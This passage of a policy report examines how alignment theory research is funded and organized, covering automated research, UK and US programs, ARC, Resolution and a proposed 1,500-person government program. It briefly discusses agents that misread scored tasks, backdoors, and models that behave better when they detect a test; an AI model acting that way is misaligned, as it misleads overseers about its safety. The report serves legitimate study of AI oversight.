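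Even when work can be tested, a good score may not mean that it achieved its purpose. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects at the research organization Arcadia Impact in which agents often misunderstood the purpose of the task they were scored on. Each run produced a couple of hundred batches of jargon-filled code changes, and researchers who looked through the records often got the wrong impression of what had happened.

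### Carlsmith's distinction

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wants AI to take over much alignment research because making superintelligence safe may require a great deal of work in a short time, and human researchers are slow and scarce. Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* sorts the work by how well anyone can check it. Some tasks, like the ten faults, have a score. In ordinary science, experiments or formal proofs can test a claim, although someone still has to interpret them. Experiments and proofs can do little to test what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, so reviewers have to judge the arguments directly, as they do in philosophy.

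Whether work counts as conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense does not depend on how much insight it takes. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith would not count it because astronomers could check its predictions. Conceptual alignment work is a broader category than Carlsmith's because it includes theorems that a computer can verify. It is harder to check whether a theorem's definitions describe the danger people care about.

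Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that developers can build AI that matches the best human experts at alignment research without relying on major advances that can't be checked. The plan is to use agents first on empirical research that improves the methods for evaluating harder work. For example, researchers could hide known errors in old arguments and measure how many an AI reviewer finds.

A reviewer that finds known errors may still miss a kind that nobody has thought of. A person can usually check an agent's claim that an argument overlooks something, but has nothing specific to check when the agent says that nothing is missing. Ecologists estimate how many fish they have not caught from the number that appear in both of two catches, and reviewers can estimate how many errors they have missed in a similar way. If one reviewer finds 12 errors, another finds 10 and they have 6 in common,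 the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. They have found 16 between them, so about four remain.

That estimate assumes the reviewers make independent mistakes, but copies of one AI model do not. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated research could convince developers that a dangerous system is safe even if no agent is trying to deceive them. Its summary explains that agents share weights and training data, their studies share methods, and the people who review them share biases.

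If ten agents each have a 30% chance of missing a flaw, and their mistakes are independent, all ten will miss it about once in 170,000 cases. But if a fifth of flaws are invisible to every agent, and each agent misses one in eight of the others, each still misses 30% overall. All ten then miss the same flaw about 20% of the time, and adding more agents cannot bring that rate below 20%.

Shared assumptions can mislead human experts as well. A reader's comment on the paper cites aircraft that flew into the ground in the 1980s and 1990s while the autopilot did what its specification required. Engineers had been checking whether the equipment met the specification. Outside researchers who studied how people use machines introduced the idea that pilots can be confused about which mode the autopilot is in.

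### Can AI models choose good questions?

Baig and colleagues designed TASTE partly to test whether AI models could judge research proposals as well as experienced researchers do. It contains 92 pairs of proposals, written by Claude Opus 4.6, on which reviewers had a strong and confident preference. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the reviewers' favorite 60% of the time. Human researchers would agree with the reviewers' choice an estimated 77% of the time.

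With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even Fable 5's result is barely distinguishable from luck. Other leading models scored near 50%, although they were among the best at long practical tasks. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different questions. When both proposals addressed the same question, models may have given too much weight to how closely each proposal answered it. Baig and colleagues think future models could catch up with people.

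The test measures agreement with experts, not whether the experts were right. A model with better judgment than the experts would lose points whenever it correctly disagreed with them. To find out whether the model or the experts judge better, someone would have to carry out both proposals in many pairs and wait for the results.

### Fewer theorists or better questions

There is a serious case that agents will make small human theory groups unnecessary. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from researchers' ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and the two sets did about equally well. The agents cost roughly $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. Gowers's group in Cambridge had been studying how people prove theorems so that it could teach computers to do it. Language models then learned to prove interesting theorems without drawing on that research, and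 the group lost one of its main reasons to exist. The same could happen to an alignment theory group.

Doğan asks why anyone should assume that AI will master proofs and stop there. Lermen (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicts a fully automated research system by 2028, and that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark sees a 60% chance of AI research without human involvement by the end of 2028. Both work for companies that benefit from such expectations, but the past year's results in mathematics make their forecasts hard to dismiss.

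The opposing argument is that good questions become more valuable when answers are easy to produce. Ten thousand agents working on a badly chosen definition will produce many correct but useless theorems. Agents also tend to converge on one approach. In the study by Chen and colleagues, 98% of the methods for reducing flattery followed the same published idea. When the researchers made agents propose only unusual methods, the result was much better for one fault and worse for another. Variety alone is therefore not enough, and someone has to decide which unusual ideas deserve a longer trial.

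For now the evidence favors the second case. Agents have succeeded when people had already specified the question, and the only direct test of their research judgment found little ability. A theory group that hires people mainly for their skill at solving stated problems is paying for something agents do cheaply. It should look for people who notice when a definition is wrong, and those people will need to spend some of their time reading and checking what the agents produce. The time available for checking, rather than the number of agents, may soon limit how much theory a program can use.

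Such people may also become harder to train. At about 11, Gowers tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and failed, but he came to understand sequences of numbers much better. The medalists fear that students will lose this kind of practice, which teaches them to ask new questions as well as answer old ones. A theory group could keep some problems for its junior members even when an agent would solve them sooner. This would slow the group somewhat, and it can't yet be sure that it will need these people in ten years. But it has no other tested way to train them.

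## Alignment research in governments and companies so far

If a government started a new program, there would be few existing places to work for people who notice when a definition is wrong. In 2026 most alignment theorists depend on a short grant, a donor or a company's goodwill. The British government has done the most to fund their work, while the US government's largest AI science program has other aims.

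| Body | Who pays | Who chooses the problems | How long the money lasts | Protected place for theorists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | British government, other governments, companies and charities | Applicants, within a published agenda | Usually 4 to 24 months | Only for the length of a grant |
| UK AI Security Institute's own staff | British government | The institute | Yearly budget, with longer commitments | No separate unit |
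| Safeguarded AI | British government, through ARIA | The program's director | Mid-2024 to the end of 2027 | A theory strand, which the director can redirect |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | US government | The Department of Commerce | Yearly budget | None |
| Genesis Mission | US government | Agencies set topics and applicants propose projects | Three years for the largest award | None for alignment |
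| OpenAI's Superalignment team | OpenAI | The team's leaders | Four years promised, ten months in practice | A promise of computing resources |
| Resolution | One charitable funder | Research directors | No end date announced | Yes, in separate divisions |
| Alignment Research Center | Donors | Its researchers | As long as donors renew | Yes, the whole organization |

### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of the British government's technology department. It tests AI models, often before their release, and advises ministers. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of just over £15 million for outside researchers. The first backers, listed in the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, included Canadian public bodies, charities, Anthropic and Amazon. Amazon offered up to £5 million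 of cloud computing. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026, and the total reached £27 million. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

UK AISI received more than 800 grant applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, about one in 13, with an average grant of roughly £450,000. The winners include two Stanford physicists, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, who study a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution. Ordinary methods produce strong models, but nobody can predict which of many possible solutions training will reach.

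Each shortlisted applicant spent about three weeks improving the proposal with an expert from the institute, who then had no vote on it. This practice is worth copying. The first stage was much more rushed. Applications closed on September 10, and UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) gave September 18 as the deadline for results, which meant judging about 100 proposals a day. Proposals also had to pass a test of "actionability", meaning clear and tangible outputs that meet real needs, which would have been hard to show in advance for theoretical work like Arrow's theorem.

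The fund had no preference between theory and experiment, but its terms favored projects with predictable steps that yield something every few months. UK AISI recommended four to six months for projects it funded directly and 6 to 24 months for others. It normally paid monthly in arrears, after a report on milestones, and could ask for part of the money back if a project wasn't finished. A theorist on the right track with a 10% chance of finishing each year would have an 81% chance of no result after two years.

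UK AISI published a long list of suggested questions, and applicants could also propose their own. *Our priority research areas* arranges the suggestions by discipline, roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical. The disciplines include complexity theory, which studies how much computation a problem requires, and learning theory, which studies what a system can learn from data and how it will behave on new data.

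One of the suggested problems came from an experiment on *debate*, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge and training rewards the winner. Researchers hope the judge can recognize a lie once an opponent points it out. When Beth Barnes tested this at OpenAI with human debaters and physics questions, dishonest debaters found a way to win. Geoffrey Irving, who had hired Barnes, told 80,000 Hours that they made arguments so complicated that neither side could find the mistake. Suppose an argument has 100 independent steps, each 99% likely to be right. An opponent can't name a bad step, but the chance that every step is right is only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%.

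Theorists responded with a version in which one system, the prover, breaks its claim into parts and the other, the estimator, gives each part a probability. They proved that if both play as well as possible, the prover's claims are correct most of the time. But the proof needs several independent pieces of evidence for a claim, and its method for constructing the estimator takes time exponential in the size of the problem. In *Computational Complexity Theory*, UK AISI asks researchers either to prove that exponential time is unavoidable or to find natural assumptions under which it isn't needed. This problem suits a theory group because experimenters found the difficulty and more experiments on today's models may not resolve it.

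In February 2026 UK AISI said a second round of grants would open that summer. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* said the institute was unlikely to run a similar program in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants. A theorist who had left a secure job for a one-year grant, expecting to apply again, would probably have had to find other funding or another job.

### The institute's theorists and Resolution

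UK AISI also employed its own alignment researchers. In its research agenda, the alignment team planned to do theory, pay others to do it, and test whether it applied to real models. UK AISI has a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, but it doesn't say how many of them work on alignment theory. The number has probably fallen in 2026, because the alignment team's leaders left to start their own organization.

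Irving, the institute's chief scientist, left with Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau of the alignment team, and more of the team followed. They and Timaeus, a small alignment theory organization, formed a nonprofit called Sequent, which has since become Resolution. Clark (2026) reported the formation of Sequent in June in *Import AI 461*. The move shows how much a government's theory work can depend on a few people. It is not evidence that government drove the theorists out, since Irving gives family reasons for leaving London and praises the institute warmly in *Reflections on AISI*. Irving also says the institute hires talented junior researchers much more easily than senior ones.

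Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a grant more than four times as large as the whole Alignment Project. Of the $160 million, $108 million is certain, and the rest depends on hiring and on how much computing the group needs. The grant process took six weeks from the first conversation. Coefficient Giving, a large American funder of AI safety work, is Resolution's only sponsor for now, which leaves the group exposed if the funder changes its mind.

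Resolution wants 40 to 80 staff within two years. That is large for a theory group, but it plans to divide them into research areas whose directors have substantial control over hiring and the choice of problems. Gillen writes in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that one area already has five people, including Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, who will continue MIRI's old work on the theory of minds and goals. Putting the areas in one organization should let partial results in one area fill gaps in another. For example, complexity theorists may prove that a debate has a safe outcome, while learning theorists find out whether training can reach it.

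Resolution is betting heavily on AI agents to do much of the research. It doesn't currently plan to hire people who need a lot of mentoring, and admits this may reduce their opportunities, though the agent foundations team plans to take interns and junior researchers later. A government program that recruits from the same small field would have to train its own theorists or compete with salaries well above what universities pay.

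### Safeguarded AI and its changes of direction

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is modeled on the Pentagon's DARPA. It appoints program directors for about three years and lets them move money quickly. Its Safeguarded AI program started in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, known as davidad. MATS, a training program for alignment researchers, puts the program's funding at about £60 million.

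Under the original plan, powerful AI systems would act only through a "gatekeeper" that required mathematical guarantees of safety. Such a guarantee needs a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a certificate that a computer can check. Suppose a controller halves a power grid's deviation x from its target every second. Then x² falls to a quarter of its value every second, so a grid that starts within safe limits stays there. Anyone can check this for every starting point at once, which no number of tests can do. For a complicated system, finding such a quantity may be very hard, even though checking it remains fairly easy.

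ARIA had set aside £18 million for a team to train AI models for this work. In November 2025 it canceled the competition for this funding shortly before applications closed. General-purpose models were improving so fast that Dalrymple expected them to gain many of the necessary skills anyway, and he thought the competition would more likely than not end without a winner. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) recounts how the agency's technology chief asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" The chief executive agreed in one call. Canceling probably saved money, but it gave applicants little warning.

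Nora Ammann replaced Dalrymple in the spring of 2026 and published a new plan in May. The £18 million went to mathematical tools. The program also stopped counting on a timely international agreement to use gatekeepers and turned to protecting society, starting with cybersecurity. Securing software is useful, but it is a different aim from making a superintelligent system pursue the right goals.

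The theorists benefited from the change, since their strand survived and the tools around it got more money. As Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI*, they are looking for a common mathematical language for systems that mix physical processes, chance and neural networks. Another strand concerns how to combine different people's views of acceptable risk, which is close to the question Helmer gave Arrow at RAND.

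Researchers funded by ARIA have less freedom than RAND's mathematicians had. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) says that directors set clear technical goals for the researchers they fund and redirect them where necessary. This suits a sponsor that must react to fast progress in AI, but it suits theorists less well if their problem takes longer than a director's term. The whole program ends in 2027.

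### What the US government has

The Department of Commerce founded the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The center tests whether AI models can do dangerous things, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and works with companies on voluntary standards. The Federation of American Scientists wants to enlarge it. The center has useful contacts with the companies, but its job is measurement, and it has no unit for alignment theory.

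The Genesis Mission is far larger, with a budget of over $5 billion to which more than 15 federal agencies contribute. In July 2026 the White House announced 18 national challenges for it, which include childhood cancer, the electricity grid, quantum computers and faster design of nuclear weapon components, but not alignment.

The Department of Energy selected the first 278 Genesis Mission projects from more than 5,000 applications, according to *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026). Universities lead 168 of them and national laboratories lead 87. The largest is a three-year, $60 million project on nuclear energy. The projects' funding is not yet secure, because the department can withdraw a selection for any reason during negotiations (Department of Energy, *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected*, 2026).

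An alignment program could still build on Genesis, whose researchers get shared access to supercomputers, AI models and software for running agents. The government could give alignment researchers the same access. The administration has also accepted part of the case for protecting theorists. The White House's *Science A New Golden Age* (2026) says that too much federal funding for universities comes as short grants for single projects. It recommends longer grants and "curiosity-driven institutes" where scientists can study fundamental questions for many years. Nobody has yet applied this advice to alignment.

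### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team that aimed to solve, within four years, the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and a co-founder, and Jan Leike. OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing resources it had secured by then to the problem.

The team worked mainly by experiment. In its best-known study, a model about as capable as GPT-2 supervised the training of GPT-4, to simulate people supervising something more capable than themselves. On language tasks, GPT-4 then performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5. This was much better than its supervisor but below its own full ability.

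Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team after ten months. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken second place to products. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for computing power and never provided the promised 20%. The team had also lost much of its influence the previous November, when Sutskever joined the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman, the chief executive.

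OpenAI disputes that it broke its word. In 2024 it told US senators that the 20% had always been for safety work across the company. The original announcement partly supports this, because it said many teams would contribute. But it assigned the computing power to aligning superintelligence, and "safety" covers much more, including the filters on ordinary products. Altman agreed with Leike that the company had much more to do. OpenAI said that moving the team's members into other research groups would integrate their work more closely with the company's other research. This is reasonable, and attached theorists at Los Alamos benefited from similar contact, but they also kept their own division and director.

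The promise was weak even as written. It covered a fifth of the computing OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, and the company was growing quickly. If its total computing had doubled every year, that fifth would have been 10% of the total after one year and just over 1% after four. OpenAI published no schedule, and no outsider could check or enforce the promise. A theory group needs less computing than this team did, but a promise of time or freedom can fail in the same way.

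No single team with the same task and promised share replaced it. John Schulman, another co-founder, took over the alignment research and left for Anthropic that August. OpenAI still does alignment research, and Mia Glaese, one of its vice presidents, said the grant to the British fund complements this internal work.

Irving told 80,000 Hours that the leading companies do hardly any theory. Irving's explanation is that experiments have worked very well for them, so they expect this to continue. Irving doubts it will, partly because of a model at Google DeepMind that had learned to avoid racist answers to factual questions. After the team also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. Irving is recruiting for a theory organization and so has an interest in this view, but concedes that the companies may be right.

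### The Alignment Research Center

Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, in 2021. Its team for testing AI models became a separate organization, METR, in 2023, so ARC could concentrate on theory. Christiano went to the US AI Safety Institute in 2024, and Jacob Hilton now leads ARC. ARC had roughly ten people in 2025, and Resolution describes it as growing.

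ARC studies *heuristic arguments*, which estimate how a system will behave without proving it. Suppose an AI system takes a disastrous action once in 900 million runs, so testers would need about that many runs to see it once. If the action requires two conditions inside the system, each of which occurs once in 30,000 runs, then three million runs would show each condition about 100 times. If the two are independent, multiplying their frequencies gives one in 900 million. If they have a common cause, the true figure could be as high as one in 30,000. ARC wants precise rules for when to assume independence and how to correct the estimate after finding a connection.

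Its main open conjecture is about circuits that reversibly scramble strings of 3n bits. There are 2²ⁿ strings that end in n zeros, and a random scrambling would turn about 2ⁿ of them into strings that also end in n zeros. For n = 10, that is about a thousand out of a million. It would be an extraordinary coincidence for a circuit never to do this. Under the conjecture, every such circuit has a reasonably short explanation that a computer can check quickly, and for 99% of random circuits the same check would reject any explanation. If something similar holds for neural networks, there might be a checkable explanation for why a network never takes a disastrous action.

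ARC's results so far are theorems and small experiments. In 2024 its researchers studied *backdoors*, hidden triggers that make a system misbehave. They proved that, in an idealized setting, if a computer can efficiently learn a kind of function, a defender can efficiently protect it against backdoors. UK AISI now asks for a natural case in which defending is possible but learning is not. Also in 2024, Gabriel Wu and Hilton compared ways to estimate how likely small language models are to produce rare outputs. Two methods beat ordinary random testing, but the better one still relied on sampling. It concentrated on inputs likely to cause the output, then corrected the estimate for that selection. This was mildly discouraging for ARC, which hopes that methods without sampling will eventually work better on large models.

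Resolution says that no nonprofit working on alignment theory, including ARC, has yet changed how companies train their most advanced models. Resolution has a reason to stress this because it is trying to raise money for a larger organization. But its founders know the field well, and the questions ARC has produced in five years of secure theoretical work are better than its tools.

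## Choosing arrangements for a government alignment program

In 2026 an alignment theorist can find secure funding at a nonprofit or daily contact with the strongest models at a company, but rarely both. A government program could try to offer both by copying arrangements from Los Alamos, Bell Labs, RAND and the Institute for Advanced Study. Each arrangement worked because of some condition, such as a sponsor that expected to use the results. An arrangement transfers if an alignment program would meet the same condition, and transfers in part if the program could meet it only for some of the work or only after changing the arrangement.

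| Arrangement | Condition that made it work | Does it transfer? |
|---|---|---|
| Attached theorists (Los Alamos) | Experiments could answer the theorists' questions | In part |
| Duty to advise engineers (Bell Labs) | Advice was free, and a manager kept urgent jobs from taking over | Yes |
| Open discussion inside a fence (Los Alamos) | Nearly everyone who needed to talk worked inside | In part |
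| Seat on the governing board (Los Alamos) | The board's decisions depended on calculations | Yes |
| Levy on the whole program (Bell Labs) | The sponsor had a steady income and expected to use the results | In part |
| Broad multi-year contract (RAND) | The sponsor could wait, and came to depend on the group | In part |
| Endowment (Institute for Advanced Study) | The donors needed no practical results | No |
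| Part-time outsiders (RAND, JASON) | Universities paid them, and someone inside knew what to ask | Yes, with rules on conflicts of interest |

### What an alignment program would lack

Everyone who designed the bomb knew what it had to do, but alignment researchers don't agree on what would count as a solution or how hard the problem is. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers how the US government could reduce the risks of a single national project to build AGI. It cites Anthropic's view that making advanced AI safe could be anything from very easy to impossible, and concludes that finding out how hard it is should be one of the project's main tasks. It proposes giving each research agenda its own team and letting teams merge if one direction looks especially promising. This is sensible when nobody knows how to divide the problem, but it assumes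 that the right agenda is already among those being pursued.

Decisive experiments are also scarce. At Los Alamos, measurements of reactor-made plutonium ended work on the plutonium gun within months. An alignment program can't make an equivalent measurement because the systems of most concern don't exist yet. It can test current models, but a model that detects a test may behave better during it than in ordinary use.

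The strongest models and many of the best-paid researchers are in private companies. *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* (Poneman, 2024) points out that the main actors, intellectual property and investment in AI are private, unlike those of the Manhattan Project. *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) puts the company's staff costs for that quarter at $107,000 per worker each month. That is about $1.28 million a year per employee, excluding most of what early employees gained from their shares. The company's stock market listing was set to make its average employee worth more than $40 million, according to *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee* (Fore, 2026).

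Finally, Congress provides much of the US government's research money one year at a time, and often late. By November 30, 2026, it had not finished the 12 annual spending bills, and funding was due to run out on December 11, according to *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026). A lapse would be the third of the year. The most likely way to avoid one was a stopgap law that keeps agencies at their existing funding levels, which does little for a program that had no funding the year before. The White House's senior science adviser also said in July that total federal research funding would fall in 2027, according to *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026). Funding alignment might therefore leave less money for the universities that train theorists.

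### Theorists among the experimenters

Attached theorists would be useful wherever an experiment can tell two theories apart, as some alignment experiments can. The tests of debate with human debaters, for example, gave theorists a definite problem to solve. But a theorist who asks what a superintelligent system would do about its off switch may have no experiment to follow, so the arrangement only partly suits an alignment program. Each theorist should follow one team for a small part of the week and change teams when that team's experiments no longer bear on the theorist's questions.

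Los Alamos eventually assigned theorists to every experimental group. A program of 1,500 people might have 100 experimental teams, so 25 theorists assigned to one team each could follow only a quarter of the teams. The theorists should choose experiments for which rival theories predict different results, and experiments that the program plans to cite as evidence that a method is safe.

Some attached theorists would have to work as guests at AI companies, because the companies have the strongest models. A guest can learn a great deal but can't insist on a change to an experiment, and the company can end the visit at any time. The program should get the company's written agreement to provide access before it promises a theorist a post there.

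The duty to advise engineers transfers more easily. Any director can copy Bell Labs' practice of giving free advice and getting rid of urgent projects quickly. Engineers would need less help with routine calculation, which AI agents now do cheaply, and more help checking whether a test measures what they think it does. They may not realize that a test has this problem, so the program needs attached theorists as well as consultants.

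### Secrecy and decisions

Free discussion at Los Alamos depended on isolation, which was tolerable because most of the people who needed to talk lived there. Isolating an alignment program would shut out company researchers, university mathematicians and the British groups. Most conceptual alignment work also doesn't require secret information. Hastings-Woodhouse similarly argues that people developing technology to check whether countries obey an AI treaty could work outside the main project with looser security clearances, because the technology is less sensitive than a powerful model.

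A theory group could also have its offices outside the secure area, with perhaps a third of its members cleared to enter. This would preserve open discussion while avoiding most of the isolation. The drawback is that an uncleared theorist might spend a year on an idea that a secret experiment has already ruled out. Cleared colleagues should therefore be allowed to say that a line of research won't work, even when they can't say why.

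The theory group's director should have a seat on the board that makes the program's technical decisions. This arrangement would also work in an alignment program because the board has to decide which experiments to run and how much to conclude from them, and theorists can often see problems with either. The seat takes little of the director's time if a separate board handles buildings and salaries.

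Hastings-Woodhouse proposes another kind of board, with legal authority from Congress to permit or forbid training larger models and using them in new ways inside the project. Its members would be civilian technical experts with full votes. In 1945, by contrast, the committee that advised the president on nuclear energy heard from a panel of four physicists who were not full members and whose recommendations nobody had to follow.

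A closer model is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees the safety of nuclear weapons facilities. The president appoints up to five experts, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. The Department of Energy can reject that board's advice, whereas Hastings-Woodhouse wants binding decisions. A simple majority would be enough for decisions that are easy to reverse, but steps such as using a newly trained model inside the project would require a larger one.

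An alignment program that trained or housed powerful models would need a board like this, but its members would be hard to choose. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk. The experts who knew these ideas also saw the risk differently, so requiring members to know them would affect the board's opinions as well as its competence. At least one member should be someone who understands the arguments for catastrophe and rejects them. The theory group's director should not be a member, because the board would sometimes have to judge methods the theorists had proposed.

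### Money that lasts

A levy would stop the engineering divisions from taking the theorists' money when a deadline approached. It would not give the theorists the steady income that Bell Labs got from telephone bills, because the program's budget would depend on Congress. A 2.5% levy on a $1 billion budget would yield $25 million, but only $15 million if Congress cut the budget by 40%. If Congress quadrupled the budget, the theorists would get $100 million and feel pressure to hire people they didn't need. The levy therefore suits a government program only in part, and it should have a minimum and a maximum in dollars.

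RAND kept its broad contract through several years of disappointing studies, at first because the Air Force could wait and later because the Air Force depended on RAND. A new theory group's sponsor would not depend on it in this way, but Congress could make the group's contract more secure by giving agencies more than a year to spend their money. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), a draft spending bill for fiscal 2027, would give the International Trade Administration $590 million and let it use $102 million of that until September 30, 2028, a year longer than the rest. Congress sometimes sets no deadline for spending research money.

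An agency with such money could pay a theory group two years ahead, and the group could usually keep working through a shutdown. A five-year contract that depends on a new appropriation every year guarantees much less than five years of funding. The US government can also normally cancel a contract for its own convenience, so the group should negotiate a termination payment. With these changes, the broad contract would partly suit a government alignment program.

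Establishing an office by statute would help a little, because it makes the office harder to abolish. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill that would do this for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). But even after authorizing funding, Congress must still provide the money in a separate law.

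The Institute for Advanced Study's endowment is a poor model for a government program. The Institute's investments earned 4% in 1951. At that rate, an income of $25 million a year requires $625 million, and Congress is unlikely to give theorists nearly two thirds of a program's annual budget with no way to get it back. Private donors could afford it. Fore reports that Anthropic's seven cofounders, all billionaires, have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. A theory group that accepted shares in an AI company should sell them at once, because otherwise it would lose money whenever its research hurt the company.

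Permanent income may also be the wrong choice for a problem that could become urgent within a decade. A fund that paid $25 million at the end of each year for ten years, and then ran out, would need only $203 million at the start, assuming the same 4% return.

### Outsiders who own shares

Part-time outside advisers would suit an alignment program well because universities would keep paying their salaries, and the program's permanent theorists could prepare questions for them. The program would need rules on the advisers' conflicts of interest. *Strange Stability* (Matias, 2026) describes a book of the same name by the historian Benjamin Wilson about scientists who advised the US government during the Cold War. According to Wilson, experts gained money and power by advising officials, campaigning for arms control in public and working for weapons makers in private.

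An alignment program would meet the same problem, since many of the people who best understand the strongest models own shares in the companies that make them. Someone who owns $40 million of shares in a company has a reason to dislike a theorem implying that its main product can't be made safe. Banning shareholders would exclude too much knowledge. The program could instead publish each adviser's financial interests and bar them from reviewing work that could affect a company whose shares they own.

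### The objection to nuclear comparisons

Gibbons argued in September 2026 that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy, while accepting that they correctly draw attention to the power of single individuals. A US president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. But the harm from a model comes later and less directly, through people who misuse it, and no government has released a nuclear weapon for the public to use and improve. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) argued that AI's spread is much harder to control because tens of firms and countries are developing it.

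These are good reasons not to copy nuclear policy. They are weaker reasons not to copy how a laboratory organized its theorists, because how well that works depends on what theorists need from their colleagues and sponsors, not on whether AI resembles a nuclear weapon. Much of the evidence also comes from outside weapons programs, from a telephone company and an endowed institute.

Changing how the program is organized can't answer part of the objection. Los Alamos could drop the plutonium gun because the design was its own. But if alignment theorists find that a training method is dangerous, companies can keep using it. A theory group can warn of the danger, but someone else must have the power to act on the warning, through a law, a treaty or the companies' agreement.

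Calling an alignment program a "Manhattan Project" can also attract the wrong supporters. Gibbons notes that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. Officials who fund an alignment program because they want to win that race will prefer research that gets products out sooner. A program's founding law should state its purpose without comparing it to the Manhattan Project, even if that comparison helped the law pass.

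Tooze (2026) argues more broadly, in *Against historic normalization*, that people in uncertain times reach for historical analogies, usually ones with reassuring endings. A list of famous theory groups carries the same risk, because people remember Los Alamos and Bell Labs for their successes. The history of these groups gives much stronger grounds for expecting an arrangement to fail when the condition it depends on is missing than for expecting theorists with every condition in their favor to solve alignment.

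### The objection to public money

Some alignment researchers would rather their field received no public money. They argue that politicians can't judge the research, so they will fund what officials can measure or what the best-known experts recommend. Large sums will attract people who relabel their existing projects as alignment. Once these people are the majority, their standards will determine which work gets attention and who gets the next grants. Cancer research can survive this because clinical trials eventually show which drugs work, but alignment has no such test for the most dangerous systems. The critics also expect public money to speed up AI development.

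Other researchers reply that governments have long paid for specialized work that politicians don't understand. France, for example, has many secure public posts in pure mathematics and excellent mathematicians. They add that private funders of AI safety also often judge applicants by superficial signs. The example of mathematics is only partly reassuring, because a correct proof about alignment may still rest on the wrong definitions.

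Both sides could be right. Suppose half of a field's 100 researchers do useful work, and public money brings in 900 more, of whom 5% do. The number of useful researchers rises from 50 to 95, but their share falls from 50% to 9.5%. The field produces more useful work, but a student looking for a good supervisor or an official looking for a good adviser is much more likely to choose badly.

A program can reduce this damage to its theory group by keeping the group small, letting theorists hire theorists and never tying funding to the number of results. It can't remove the danger, because officials will still help choose the first director. They may also be getting worse at such choices. The Federal News Network commentary *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) calls for the government to rebuild its expertise. The program should also leave privately funded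 theory groups enough staff to survive, so that someone independent of the government can say when its theorists are wrong.

The worry about speeding up AI is harder to answer, because a proof about when training succeeds may help people build stronger systems as well as safer ones. The theory group can hold back a result like this, but nobody can promise to recognize every one in time.

### A program of 1,500 people

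Suppose a program has 1,500 people, a budget of $1 billion a year and a theory group of 25. If each theorist costs $1 million a year, including support staff and travel, the group makes up 1.7% of the staff and costs $25 million, or 2.5% of the budget.

To test that assumption, the table below also uses Anthropic's average staff cost and twice that average, since good theorists may cost more than average. It also includes a hypothetical $400 million for computing from the program's budget, with 5% of this reserved for theorists.

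| Case | Cost per theorist | Staff | Reserved computing | Total | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumption | $1 million | $25 million | None | $25 million | 2.5% |
| Anthropic's average | $1.28 million | $32 million | None | $32 million | 3.2% |
| Twice Anthropic's average | $2.57 million | $64 million | None | $64 million | 6.4% |
| Starting assumption with computing | $1 million | $25 million | $20 million | $45 million | 4.5% |
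| Twice Anthropic's average with computing | $2.57 million | $64 million | $20 million | $84 million | 8.4% |

A program of this size can afford the group, since even the most expensive case takes less than a tenth of the budget, but it can't match the gains from company shares. Paying 25 theorists $40 million each would take $1 billion, the program's entire annual budget. The program would have to recruit people who care more about freedom, interesting colleagues and the problem itself than about money. Some may be former company employees who no longer need the money.

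Ordinary federal salaries are far below $1 million, which is a reason to make the group an independent nonprofit, as RAND was. But on many contracts the government also limits how much of one person's pay a contractor can charge, so the group might need an exception, or a private donor to cover the difference.

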